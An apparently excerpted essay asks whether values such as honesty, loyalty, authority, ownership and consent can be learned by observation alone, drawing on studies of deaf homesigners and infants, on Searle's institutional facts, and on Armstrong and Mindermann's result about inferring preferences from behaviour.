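Surian and colleagues suggest that a universal principle of justice might require only that people treat like cases alike and different cases differently. That leaves open which differences matter, and cultures disagree about this. When children choose a principle other than equality, those in the United States tend to favour merit, while those in some other cultures may favour need. A child can learn part of her culture's answer by watching who gets what. She will learn less by watching when there are competing claims, such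 as when one brother did more of the work and the other missed lunch, because people often settle such cases by arguing over whose claim is stronger.

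## Honesty and the need to represent beliefs

People who saw exactly how Leo and Max divided their sweets could still argue about whether the division was fair. Honesty poses a different difficulty, because it depends partly on what a person believes. Someone can see and hear everything that passes between two people and still not know whether one of them was honest.

### Truthfulness and sincerity

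Suppose a walker asks a farmer whether the footbridge is open, and the farmer says it is. Her answer is true if the bridge is open, and sincere if she believes it is. Most answers are both, but an answer can be one without being the other.

| | The farmer believes the bridge is open | The farmer believes the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| **The bridge is open** | Truthful and sincere | Truthful by accident, but insincere |
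| **The bridge is closed** | An honest mistake | A lie |

Honesty depends more on saying what you believe than on saying what is true. Nobody would call a farmer dishonest for saying a bridge is open if she didn't know that a flood had closed it ten minutes earlier.

To lie is to say something you believe is untrue in order to make someone else believe it. By this definition, the farmer also lies if she says the bridge is open while mistakenly believing it is closed. Some people would call her answer a lie only if it were false, but she is dishonest either way.

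Deceiving someone means deliberately getting them to believe something you think is untrue. You can do this without lying. If the farmer knows that the bridge closed at noon, she can truthfully say "My brother crossed it this morning" and let the walker conclude that it is still open. A lie fails to deceive if the walker doesn't believe it.

An onlooker who understands English could use a microphone in the farmyard and a camera at the bridge to check whether the farmer's answer was true. No device records whether she believed it, so the onlooker would have to infer that, perhaps from earlier footage of her walking up to the barrier and turning back.

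### Why watching might not be enough

This suggests an argument that people can't learn about honesty just by watching others:

1. Honesty is a relation between what someone communicates and what she believes.
2. To recognise it, a learner needs false-belief understanding, which means grasping that someone can believe, and act on, something untrue.
3. People don't acquire false-belief understanding by watching others without sharing a language with them.
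4. So people can't learn to recognise honesty by watching alone.

If the farmer gave her false answer by mistake, she had a false belief herself, and if she lied, she was trying to give the walker one. A learner who assumed that everyone knows what he knows couldn't make sense of either, because he would think that the farmer and the walker both knew the bridge was closed.

The claim about watching is hard to test because hearing children usually start to pass standard false-belief tests at about four, and by then they have listened to years of conversation.

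### Deaf adults without a shared language

Homesigners are deaf people who have acquired no shared language and communicate by gestures developed at home. They have spent their lives watching people whose conversations they can't follow. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 26 to 35. They compared this group with six deaf adults who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language as children, and with eight hearing Spanish speakers who, like the homesigners, had little or no schooling.

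The homesigners understood what other people could see. When a picture of a cat faced them and a picture of a cap faced the experimenter, they could all identify which one the experimenter saw. They also did about as well as the other groups at choosing the photograph that matched the experimenter's view of a mug or a toy truck.

In another test, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid the print face down while it developed, and replaced the duck with a truck. All four homesigners knew that the photograph would show the duck. They could evidently keep an outdated picture separate from what was in front of them, and a photograph can be out of date in much the same way as a belief.

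To test whether people understood false beliefs with as little language as possible, Gagne and Coppola first tricked the participants. In one task, each participant saw plates of one, two and four cookies, chose the plate of four, and discovered that those cookies were ceramic. Then a newcomer arrived, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. The other task used a matchbox with a key inside. The participant had to predict whether the newcomer would match the box with something to light or with a lock.

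| Test | Homesigners who passed | Nicaraguan signers who passed | Spanish speakers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated photograph | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Ceramic cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Key in a matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies and match the matchbox with the lock, as if the newcomer already knew about the tricks. They can't just have forgotten the tricks, because then they would have gone by appearances and answered correctly. Once the newcomer had discovered each trick, the homesigners correctly predicted the newcomer's next choice.

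But four people is a small sample. Half of the 14 people in the comparison groups passed the cookie test. If each homesigner had the same 50% chance of passing, all four would fail about 6% of the time. Only 4 of the 14 passed the matchbox test, and at that rate, all four homesigners would fail about 26% of the time.

The homesigners may also have had a good reason for their wrong answers. Gagne and Coppola point out that hearing people ran the tests, and that deaf people often find that hearing people know things they couldn't have seen, such as who is running down the hall. After years of this, a deaf person might expect the newcomer to know about the cookies too.

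Lack of schooling is a less convincing explanation, because some of the Spanish speakers passed without any schooling. However, at least half of the Spanish speakers failed each test after a lifetime of conversation. Either sharing a language isn't enough for people to understand false beliefs, or these tests are hard for other reasons.

A larger study had similar results. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested 35 deaf people in Peru, aged 6 to 22, who had up to 16 years' experience of a language. Thirty-four passed the photograph test, but only 7 passed the false-belief test based on misleading appearances, like the one with the cookies, and 11 passed the one based on unexpected contents, like the one with the matchbox. Older participants with more language experience were more likely to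 pass the appearance test, but language experience did not predict who passed the contents test. The results therefore only partly support the claim in the study's title.

### Learning signs for thinking

Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s. When the first schools brought deaf children together, the children began to create a sign language, which later groups learned and developed further. Signs for mental states, such as thinking and knowing, appeared fairly late.

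In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. Adults who had learned an early form of their sign language as children used few signs for mental states and failed a false-belief test that required little language. Those whose language developed during the two years also improved on the test. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language promotes this understanding beyond the effect of social experience.

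A change within the same people is stronger evidence than a difference between groups, though other things in their lives may also have changed. Not everyone seems to have improved. Five of the six signers in Gagne and Coppola's study had taken the same tests about ten years earlier and did no better the second time.

Deafness itself doesn't seem to keep children from understanding false beliefs. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) describes a study in which Peterson and Siegal gave children three false-belief tests. Deaf children who had grown up with a signer at home passed 2.73 tests on average, and hearing preschoolers passed 2.52. Deaf signers from hearing families passed only 1.44, although their teachers rated their language about as highly as that of the other deaf children. So the age at which a child starts conversing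 may matter, as well as how well the child eventually signs or speaks.

People who learn a language late can still understand much about minds. In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, Morgan and Kegl (2006) had 22 deaf Nicaraguans retell a silent cartoon in which a man sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes and argues with himself about whether to return it. Those who had learned to sign after age 10 did worse on false-belief tests than those who had learned earlier, but they could still describe what was going on in the man's mind. They could follow his temptation to keep the money, which matters for honesty in a broad sense, but temptation is about what he wants, and wants may be easier to read from behaviour than beliefs are.

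In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (2023), the philosopher Endre Begby objects to drawing any conclusions about homesigners from false-belief tests. Begby points out that in everyday communication, homesigners make sure the other person is looking before they gesture, and they repeat or change a gesture if the other person hasn't understood. Begby argues that this requires an awareness of what other people do and don't know, and that such observations should count for at least as much as a false-belief test.

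This is a serious objection to describing homesigners as generally poor at understanding people. It is a weaker defense of the idea that watching is enough to learn about honesty. It is easier to see that a man doesn't know where his glasses are than to work out that he thinks they are in the kitchen, and an onlooker may need to work out what someone believes to tell a mistake from a lie.

People without a shared language probably have trouble learning to understand that others can hold false beliefs, but the evidence is too thin to say that nobody could. It also doesn't show that the information is missing from what they see. The homesigners must have seen people look for things in the wrong place thousands of times, and a different kind of learner might learn more from the same scenes.

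### Telling a lie from a mistake

False-belief tests are only indirectly about honesty. Kelly, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *The Understanding of Communicative Intentions in Children with Severe-to-Profound Hearing Loss*, tested whether children could recognise a lie. An experimenter showed each child a piece of mouldy bread and covered the mould with jam. One toy bear, Tom, watched, while another, Ben, sat with his back turned, listening to music through headphones. A hungry third bear then asked whether the bread was all right to eat, and both the others said it was.

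Two bears, Tom and Ben, said the same thing about the same mouldy bread, but Tom lied and Ben made a mistake. The experimenter asked the child whether each bear knew about the mould, and whether he had lied or made a mistake. The experimenter also asked whether either bear was naughty, and why.

Hearing children answered almost perfectly by the age of seven. The 26 children in the main deaf group had hearing parents. They were about nine and a half on average, but their English vocabulary was typical of children aged nearly six. They averaged 2.15 out of 4, while hearing children of the same age all scored 4. Hearing children with similar vocabularies, who were about four years younger, averaged 2.77, which was not reliably different from the deaf children's score.

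Ten deaf children who had grown up with two signing parents did exactly as well as hearing children of the same age. Most were over seven, though, so the test might have been too easy to reveal a small delay.

The deaf children with hearing parents had trouble even though they knew which bear had seen the mould. Kelly and colleagues left out children who got this wrong, but only one child in that group did. A child can evidently know what a speaker knows without recognising what he is trying to do by speaking.

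Alternatively, the children may not have known the word "lie". Kelly and colleagues asked about naughtiness for this reason, since British parents use "naughty" with children much more often than "lie" or "mistake". The deaf children did much worse than hearing children of their age on that question too. This makes vocabulary a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a child might understand that Tom was deceiving his friend without having learned that adults call this naughty.

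The result suggests that limited conversation delays children's recognition of lies. Conversation could help, for example, by exposing children to lies and mistakes, or to adults discussing why somebody lied. The result doesn't directly support the claim that watching is insufficient, since all these children had some language.

### Infants and false beliefs

If infants already understand false beliefs, the argument loses its third premise. Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, describe a looking-time experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon with 15-month-olds. An actor reached for a watermelon in one of two boxes, and the watermelon then moved to the other box, sometimes without the actor seeing. The infants' looking suggested they expected an actor who hadn't seen the move to reach into the original box.

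The infants may only have learned that people go where they last saw something. They could use that rule to predict what the actor will do without attributing any belief to the actor. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, discuss this possibility and note that many laboratories have failed to repeat such findings.

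Infants also hear a great deal of speech, which may affect what they expect. Meristo and Surian describe an eye-tracking study of ten deaf toddlers with hearing parents and ten hearing toddlers, averaging nearly two years old. The deaf toddlers did as well as the hearing toddlers when a character had a true belief, but worse when the belief was false. If false-belief understanding developed regardless of conversation, the two groups should have done equally well. Twenty toddlers are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes infants a weaker counterexample.

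Older deaf children may also find wordless tests harder than spoken ones. Meristo and colleagues tested twelve Estonian children with cochlear implants, which send sound signals directly to the auditory nerve. The children did better than chance on false-belief stories that an experimenter told with dolls, but not on tests that used picture cards or a silent cartoon. Perhaps the spoken stories drew their attention to what the characters thought. But their average scores on the spoken stories and the picture cards were almost the same (1.8 and 1.75 out of 3), so this contrast is weak.

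Pyers's view in Scientific American's *Reading Minds* is that infants might also have an early, limited understanding, which language later makes more useful. This would explain why an infant might look towards the right box while an adult homesigner predicts the wrong plate, though Gagne and Coppola gave the homesigners no looking test. If Pyers is right, watching may be enough for someone to expect another person to look in the wrong place, but not for her to work out that a speaker is trying to send her there.

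### Deception without words

When a footballer falls clutching his shin and the replay shows that nobody touched him, viewers can recognise the deception with the sound off. The argument allows for this because its first premise is about communication in general.

The footballer is an easy case because he can hardly be mistaken about whether somebody kicked him. Once the viewer knows that the signal was false, she has little need to ask what he believed. If a man at a fork in the path points a walker towards a bog, the signal is just as false, but the man may have believed it was the right way. The viewer is again in the position of the onlooker at the farm.

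So a learner without language might learn to recognise deception where honest mistakes are unlikely. This weakens the conclusion that people can't learn about honesty by watching, at least for the clearest cases. Gagne and Coppola didn't test whether homesigners can spot a misleading gesture. Such a test would be more relevant to honesty than predictions about cookies.

Some animals seem to punish false signals. Biologists have reported that paper wasps are more aggressive towards a weak rival whose face has the markings of a strong one. This aggression doesn't require the rival to believe anything about its own face, or its attackers to have any idea what it believes.

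The wasps' behaviour challenges the premise that honesty depends on belief. If honesty only required signals to match the facts, enforcing it would take neither language nor an understanding of minds. But the wasps are responding to something closer to accuracy. Nothing in their behaviour suggests they would treat a mistaken rival differently from a deceitful one, whereas people who care about honesty do make that distinction.

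### Learning from speech and facts together

A learner who understands speech and can check the facts is in a much better position than a homesigner. Suppose a girl spends the summer on the farm and hears people tell walkers about the bridge, the tides and the buses. She can often find out later whether they were right. If her uncle is right 95 times out of 100 and a neighbour only 60, she learns whose statements match the world more often.

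She has learned about truthfulness without needing an idea of belief, but she can't yet tell whether the neighbour is a liar or is going by an old bus timetable.

She could improve by keeping track of what people have seen. If someone saw that the bridge was closed and says it is open, she could count that as a lie. This rule would give the right answers about Tom and Ben, and she would only need to understand who has seen what. It would give the wrong answer if the neighbour had looked at the barrier without noticing it, or had forgotten about it. She would also miss a lie by someone who had only heard about the closure.

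The direction of people's errors is another clue. A stallholder who honestly miscounts apples should give customers too many about as often as too few. If he made ten mistakes and each was equally likely to go either way, all ten would favour him only about one time in a thousand. But a man who badly wants a profit might also miscount in his own favour without realising it.

The best clue to whether speakers are sincere may be what they do. If the farmer says the bridge is open and then takes the long way round to the village, her behaviour doesn't fit her words. This can expose insincerity even when the statement is true, which checking the facts can't do. But the farmer might be taking the long way to visit a friend, so the girl has to consider what the farmer wants as well as what she believes.

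With enough of these clues, the girl could tell most everyday lies from mistakes. This weakens the premise that recognising honesty requires false-belief understanding. The premise is more plausible for unusual cases, such as the farmer's remark about her brother, which is true but misleading, so the girl has to work out what it would lead the walker to believe.

Speech may also help people form the idea of a false belief. De Villiers and de Villiers emphasise sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread", which can be true even if Miriam baked nothing. Sentences with "thought that" work the same way, but a child can't observe a thought, whereas she can hear what people say and check whether it is true. She may well have heard somebody complain, "You said you fed the dog but you did not!" Once she understands how a true sentence can report a false statement, she may find it easier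 to understand how one can report a false belief.

Three-year-olds have trouble with such sentences. In one test, they hear that a woman said she had found her slipper, and then learn that it was really a mouse. When an experimenter asks what the woman said she had found, they answer "mouse". Four- and five-year-olds answer "slipper".

De Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children aged three to five for several months. By the end, the children's understanding of these sentences was the main direct influence on their false-belief reasoning in the researchers' statistical model. Vocabulary and the ability to hold back an automatic response had contributed earlier. They also cite a training experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. In it, Mandarin-speaking children who were trained on sentences of this kind, using verbs of speaking, improved at reasoning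 about false beliefs.

The same grammar seems to matter less for children learning Cantonese, which barely distinguishes these sentences from others. These children can still hear what someone said and find out that it was untrue, so the chance to compare words with facts may matter more than the form of the sentence.

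## Harm, loyalty and values that rest on agreements

An observer who understood no words could still see that one child had hit another and made him cry. Keeping a promise is much harder to see, because it depends on an agreement that may have left no visible trace. Loyalty, authority, ownership and several other values seem to fall somewhere between these cases. To place each one, we have to ask what such an observer would need to detect.

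### Harm and comfort

Infants react to attacks well before they can talk about them. In *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants*, Kanakogi, Okumura and colleagues (2013) showed 10-month-olds an animation of a ball and a cube, in which one shape chased the other, hit it seven times and then crushed it. An experimenter then put a real ball and cube on the table, and 16 of 20 infants reached for the one that matched the victim. When other infants saw the two shapes make similar movements without touching, only 9 of 20 reached for the shape in the victim's role.

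The infants avoided the attacker and were also drawn to the victim. In a second experiment, a third shape, the bystander, moved around on its own. Of 12 infants, 10 preferred the victim to the bystander, and 10 of 12 others preferred the bystander to the attacker.

The victim never cried, so the infants must have relied on what the attacker did to it. Kanakogi and colleagues call this rudimentary sympathy. But the groups were small, and the much larger ManyBabies project, which also measured reaching, found no preference for helpers.

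An observer also has to tell harm that wrongs someone from harm that doesn't. A dentist pulling a tooth causes more pain than a pickpocket does, so the amount of pain doesn't show whether someone has been wronged. Infants seem to consider who is being harmed. In *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, they looked for 11.85 seconds when someone hit a character that had shared things unfairly, and for 6.39 seconds when the victim had shared fairly. But in the research that Surian and colleagues reviewed, infants looked longer when the victim had been fair. Because these results conflict, it is hard to say whether infants think anyone deserves to be hit.

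Recognising care may depend on having received it. *Cradle of Social Knowledge* (Spokes and Spelke, 2017) describes experiments in which a large character and a small one moved together and then separated, and the small one cried like a baby. Infants aged 12 to 16 months looked longer when the large character kept moving away than when it came back, but only if they were securely attached, meaning roughly that they relied on a parent for comfort. Insecurely attached infants watched the same animation and showed no such difference. Perhaps the securely attached infants had learned what to expect from being picked up and soothed, an experience a camera lacks. But securely and insecurely attached infants also differ in other ways, including in what they have seen at home.

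### Close relationships and groups

A woman who walks past a crying stranger may be unkind. If the person crying is her sister, she may be disloyal too, although the two scenes could look alike. An observer has to know who is close to whom to recognise loyalty.

In *Early concepts of intimacy*, Thomas, Woo and colleagues (2022) tested whether infants use shared saliva as a clue to close relationships. Infants aged 8.5 to 10 months watched a woman bite an orange slice, put it in a puppet's mouth and then put it back in her own. Another woman rolled a ball back and forth with the same puppet. Then the puppet sat between the women and started to cry. Sixteen of 20 infants looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, and on average she got 67% of the time the infants spent looking at either woman.

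The infants looked at both women about equally when the two played peek-a-boo, so they didn't simply prefer the woman who had shared food. Other infants also looked at both equally when the crying puppet was new and had shared food with neither woman, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When babies see people swap spit, they know what’s what* (2022).

In another version, without food, a woman put her finger in her own mouth, then in one puppet's mouth, then back in her own. With a second puppet, she touched foreheads instead. When she later seemed upset, infants mostly looked at the puppet that had shared her saliva. The researchers also questioned children aged 5 to 7, who thought friends and relatives were equally likely to share sweets or a scooter, but expected people who ate with the same spoon to be family.

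In *Do infants use cues of saliva-sharing to infer close relationships?*, Ciftci, Kominsky and Csibra (2025) repeated the orange experiment with the original videos and 50 infants in Austria. Only 29 looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, which is close to chance. The infants did spend 59% of their looking time on her, reliably more than half, but the effect was about half as large as in the original study.

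Ciftci and colleagues also doubt that saliva was the clue, since none was visible in the videos. The infants may have noticed only that one woman fed the puppet. Even the finger version resembles the way some parents pass chewed food to their babies. A better test would show a woman feeding the puppet without biting the slice first.

Infants could see the clue, whether it was saliva or feeding, without understanding any words. Rebecca Saxe, the senior researcher on the original study, says in MIT News' *Babies can tell who has close relationships based on one clue* that babies have to learn which relationships carry moral obligations by watching what happens around them. The experiments support a weaker claim, because an infant can expect a woman to comfort a puppet without thinking that she owes it comfort.

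People can also be loyal to groups that include strangers. In *Infants possess an abstract expectation of ingroup support*, Jin and Baillargeon (2017) used invented group names to tell 17-month-olds which group each of two women belonged to. If both belonged to the same group, infants looked longer when one ignored the other's need for help than when she helped. They looked equally long at both outcomes if the women belonged to different groups or nobody had said which groups they were in.

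Visible marks can signal group membership, just as names can. *When Are Similar Individuals a Group?* reports that 12-month-olds expected people in matching outfits to favour each other. They didn't expect this if one of the outfits served a practical purpose, so they weren't relying on appearance alone.

Loyalty is easier to recognise when someone has to give something up for it. *Study finds 2-year-olds already expect ingroup loyalty to trump personal preferences* (Steimer, 2026) describes experiments by Lin Bian and Renée Baillargeon in which toddlers saw that someone privately preferred a toy endorsed by a member of another group. The toddlers expected her to choose her own group's toy while the outsider was present, and her favourite once the outsider had left.

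The toddlers seem to have expected loyal behavior, which a disloyal person can also show. A spy, for example, may salute the flag with the rest of his regiment until he steals its maps, and an observer who saw only the parades would have no reason to suspect him.

### Power and authority

Infants can predict who will win a simple conflict. In *Big and Mighty* (Thomsen, 2011), infants aged 11 to 16 months watched a large block and a small one, both with faces, try to cross a platform in opposite directions. The blocks bumped into each other three times, and then one bowed down and moved out of the way. Infants looked for 20.0 seconds when the large block gave way and 12.0 seconds when the small one did. The difference disappeared when each block made the same movements alone. In another experiment, 10-month-olds also seemed to expect the small block to yield, but 8-month-olds did not.

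In *How do preschoolers and adults ascribe authority?*, preschoolers still attributed more authority to taller people, whereas adults attributed more to people who refused to help.

But a mugger usually gets his way too, and nobody thinks he has authority over his victims. In *Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies*, Margoni, Baillargeon and Surian (2018) tested whether 21-month-olds can tell respect from fear. In one animation, three characters bowed to a leader and gave her their ball. In another, a bully hit them and took it. The leader or bully later told the three characters to go to bed, and they went into a house. They then either stayed inside or came back out. Each row of the table is based on 16 infants.

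| Who gave the order | Seconds looking when the three disobeyed | Seconds looking when they obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, who then left | 43.5 | 34.1 |
| Bully, who then left | 41.4 | 45.1 |
| Bully, who stayed | 44.0 | 35.1 |
| Friendly character without power, who then left | 35.7 | 42.5 |

Infants seem to have expected the three to obey the leader even when she was away, but to obey the bully reliably only while she was there to hit them. They looked longer when the three obeyed the friendly character, so they didn't expect obedience to just anyone nice.

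The film showed the bowing and hitting, but the characters gave their orders aloud. Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that infants might have seen the leader either as someone with a right to give orders or as someone the others admired.

A traffic officer has a right to stop cars because somebody appointed her and other people accept that the appointment gives her this right. A man who wears the same uniform to a fancy-dress party has no such right, even if drivers stop for him on the way there.

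### Searle's institutional facts

The philosopher John Searle calls facts of this kind institutional facts. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note buys bread only because people accept it as money. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the general form as "X counts as Y in C", where C is the context. Handing over a note and leaving with a loaf counts as a purchase in a bakery. The formula can be applied to its own results. Certain sounds count as an English sentence, some sentences count as promises, some promises count as contracts, and one kind of contract counts as getting married.

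Institutional facts bring rights and duties, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. These facts are also not matters of individual opinion. *Social Ontology* (2006), also by Searle, points out that someone who denies such a fact is mistaken, even though the fact depends on people's acceptance.

His argument that institutional facts need language goes roughly like this:

1. The physical features of a banknote don't make it money, and the sound of "I promise" doesn't make it a promise.
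2. So people must represent these things as money or as a promise, and accept that they are.
3. Only language allows people to give something a status by representing it as already having that status.
4. So money and promises can't exist without language.

Searle models the third step on someone ending a meeting by saying "The meeting is adjourned", but people needn't be so formal. If the members of a group keep saying they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, they are treating her as the boss. Sometimes there is no object to see or to give a status to. Most money, for example, exists only as bank records.

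The third step is the most doubtful. *Searle on social ontology* (2011) calls this part of the theory dogmatic and quotes Searle making an exception for language itself. If people could establish the meanings of words without already having a language, then at least one shared practice began without language, and a critic can reasonably ask why property couldn't have begun that way too.

Hindriks argues in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* that Searle overestimates the role of language. For Hindriks, "X counts as Y" differs from an ordinary rule about what people may or must do mainly in wording. For example, "This is Ana's bicycle" would be a short way of saying that other people may not take it without her permission. If so, an observer might learn much of what ownership involves by watching who takes the bicycle, who objects and who gives it back.

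Even if Searle is right that a community needs language to create institutional facts, an outsider might detect some of those facts without understanding the language. For example, someone who repeatedly saw a group wait for Sally could guess that she was in charge.

### Who owns the kite

Ownership is a good test of Searle's view because part of it is visible. Young children tend to assume that whoever had a thing first owns it. If a boy sees Nadia with a kite and later sees Omar flying it, he will probably think the kite is Nadia's. He could apply this rule to a silent film and often be right.

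The rule fails when things change hands by agreement. Nadia may have lent, given or sold Omar the kite, and the handover could look the same in each case. Waiting to see whether the kite comes back wouldn't settle the question, because Omar might have borrowed it and forgotten to return it. Under the rule, a shopkeeper would also still own everything that customers buy and carry out.

Some critics of Searle point out that dogs and their wild relatives mark territories, which might be a kind of property without language. A defender of Searle can reply that intruders may respect the marks only because the animal that made them could come back and attack, as with the absent bully. Nadia, by contrast, still owns the kite when she is asleep or when Omar is too big for her to stop him.

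Children's rule about first possession doesn't settle the dispute, because children who can answer questions about whose kite it is already know words like "mine".

### Scenes that differ only in what people agreed

**Promises.** A man waits outside a cinema for an hour, but his friend doesn't come. She may have promised on Monday to meet him there, or she may have said only that she would come if she finished work early. A video of him waiting would look the same in both cases, but she broke a promise only in the first.

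People's later behavior can help show whether they are doing something together. *Levels of Social Sharing and Clinical Implications for Severe Social Withdrawal* recounts an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Two friends out for a walk may look like two strangers walking side by side. If one walker suddenly turns off, the other will probably be surprised or protest if they are friends, but won't care if they are strangers.

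But protest isn't a reliable sign of a promise. *The Sense of Commitment* suggests that when people need someone's contribution to reach a goal, they may expect it by default, without any agreement. If so, the man outside the cinema might feel let down by a friend who had promised nothing. A feeling of commitment could also arise without language, which counts against the view that everything resembling a promise requires it.

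**Consent.** Removing a sleeping patient's appendix is treatment if she agreed to the operation, but a serious wrong if she agreed only to an examination under anaesthetic, even though the surgeon's hands move in exactly the same way in both cases.

Refusal is often visible, because people pull away or shake their heads. But people can give in without consenting, as the characters did when they let the bully take their ball. Even a clear "yes" may not be valid consent if the surgeon lied about the risks. An observer therefore needs to know what the patient agreed to, what she understood and whether she was free to refuse.

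**Privacy.** A woman hands a colleague her phone, and he swipes through twenty photographs. She may have asked him to look at all of them or only at the first. To judge whether he violated her privacy, the observer would have to know how much she agreed to show him.

Much of privacy depends on custom rather than explicit agreement, so watching people could teach more about privacy than about promises. People close doors, turn their screens away and knock before they enter. But they also reveal secrets by talking, and in a silent film, a doctor telling dinner guests about a patient's illness could look just like one telling them about a holiday.

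**Dignity.** A close-up shows a man having his head shaved while people laugh. He may have volunteered to raise money for a hospital, or his guards may be humiliating him. Whether the scene violates his dignity depends largely on what he agreed to and what a shaved head means in his society.

His dignity is harder to fit into Searle's account. Searle bases human rights on collective acceptance, and Hindriks objects that this can't explain why people have these rights even where nobody recognises them. The same objection applies to dignity. If everyone in a town, including the prisoners, accepted that prisoners deserved no respect, most people elsewhere would say that the townspeople were wrong. An observer who learned about dignity only by watching the townspeople would learn their mistake too.

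In the table, "agreement" includes customs that people accept without ever discussing them.

| Value | What an observer can see | What must be inferred about minds | What exists only through agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and avoiding harm | Injury, crying, comforting | Intentions, hidden suffering | Little, apart from permission to cause some injuries |
| Loyalty | Feeding, matching clothes, costly help | Whether the loyalty is sincere | Membership of some groups |
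| Authority | Size, bowing, obedience | Respect or fear | The right to give orders |
| Ownership | Who had a thing first, who returns it | Whether a handover was a loan or a gift | On Searle's view, the right to the thing |
| Promise-keeping | The later act, any protest | What each person understood | The promise |
| Consent | Nodding, resistance | Understanding, freedom from fear | The permission |
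| Privacy | Closed doors, people looking away | What someone wants to keep private | Many limits on looking and telling |
| Dignity | Gestures of respect or contempt | Humiliation, the intention to degrade | The meaning of many gestures, but arguably not dignity itself |

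## From what people do to what they ought to do

Values concern what people ought to do, but the visible signs of a value are all things that people do. Even an observer who saw everything might therefore learn people's practices without learning their standards. For example, most drivers may exceed the speed limit, and everyone in a village may buy bread on Saturdays without thinking they have to. Someone who learned only by watching might conclude that speeding was fine and that buying the bread was a duty.

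### One record, many explanations

It is already hard to tell from behaviour what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each possible act a number for how much she wants it. The planner turns those wants into choices, and includes all her habits of reasoning and weaknesses. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function, but an observer sees only the choices.

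In symbols, *p(R) = π*, where *R* is the reward function, *p* is the planner and *π* is everything the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the equation true. The proof is short because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

Suppose Ella has four biscuits and her brother has none, and she always keeps three and gives him one. All the explanations in this table predict her behaviour perfectly.

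| Reward for keeping three | Reward for sharing equally | How Ella chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She does what she wants most |
| −1 | 0 | She does what she wants least |
| 0 | 0 | She keeps three whatever she wants |

In the second row, Ella wants to share equally and always does the opposite. A more sensible explanation, that she wants to share equally but gives in to temptation, fits her behavior just as well.

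More footage wouldn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what Ella would do in every situation. If she shared equally with her friends, each explanation could account for that too.

Choosing the simplest explanation of Ella's behaviour probably won't pick out a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the silly ones contain almost nothing else. A sensible one must also describe her tastes and her particular weaknesses, so it will probably be longer. It also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses both what she wants and how she acts on it. This argument about simplicity is less secure than the proof because it depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled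 which languages count as reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. They compare this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Their result is about a smaller problem than Hume's, because an observer who knew what Ella wants still wouldn't know how many biscuits she ought to give away.

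I think the result rules out learning about values from behaviour without any assumptions, but it doesn't rule out learning about them without language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions. One might be that people usually take what they want when it is easy to get. This is similar to the assumption in the model of helping that agents usually choose the better option. A learner could be born with such an assumption, or an engineer could build it in, without anyone explaining it in words.

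### Standards that people don't follow

People also break standards they accept. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave children four scented stickers and let them share any number with a child who would visit later. They asked a second group how many they should share, and a third group how many they would share.

| Age | Stickers shared | Stickers children said they should share | Stickers children predicted they would share |
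|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 0.94 |
| 5–6 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| 7–8 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.09 |

An observer who saw only what the youngest children did would think their rule was to keep nearly everything.

Smith and colleagues conclude that young children know the norm but give it more weight as they get older. Even the youngest children applied the standard to themselves, saying that they should share almost equally. They weren't copying selfishness they expected from others, because they guessed that another child had shared 2.82 stickers on average. Weak willpower doesn't seem to be why they shared less than older children, since they predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, and scores on a test of self-control didn't explain the age difference.

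Another possibility is that the youngest children were repeating what adults had told them, so the standard they stated would be more the adults' than their own. Only 11 children aged 3 or 4 made a real choice about sharing, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But an observer who watched the oldest children would get close to the right answer, so how misleading behaviour is depends partly on who is being observed.

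### Protest, punishment and correction

A standard can show in people's behavior even when someone breaks it. Ella might hide her third biscuit when her father comes in. Her brother might shout, her father might take the biscuit away, and she might hand it over looking ashamed. Nobody reacts like this when a villager buys bread on a Tuesday, because that breaks no standard.

Young children produce some of these traces. NPR Illinois (2015) describes experiments in which a puppet stole things by moving a turntable. Given the chance, three-year-olds returned the things to their owner nearly 60% of the time, and they intervened for puppets as well as for themselves.

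Infants may expect such reactions before they can talk. In *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) showed 11-month-olds two cartoon characters doing the same thing, such as knocking two balls together. A third character either copied them or did something else, such as throwing the balls in the air. The first two then either welcomed the third or turned away angrily.

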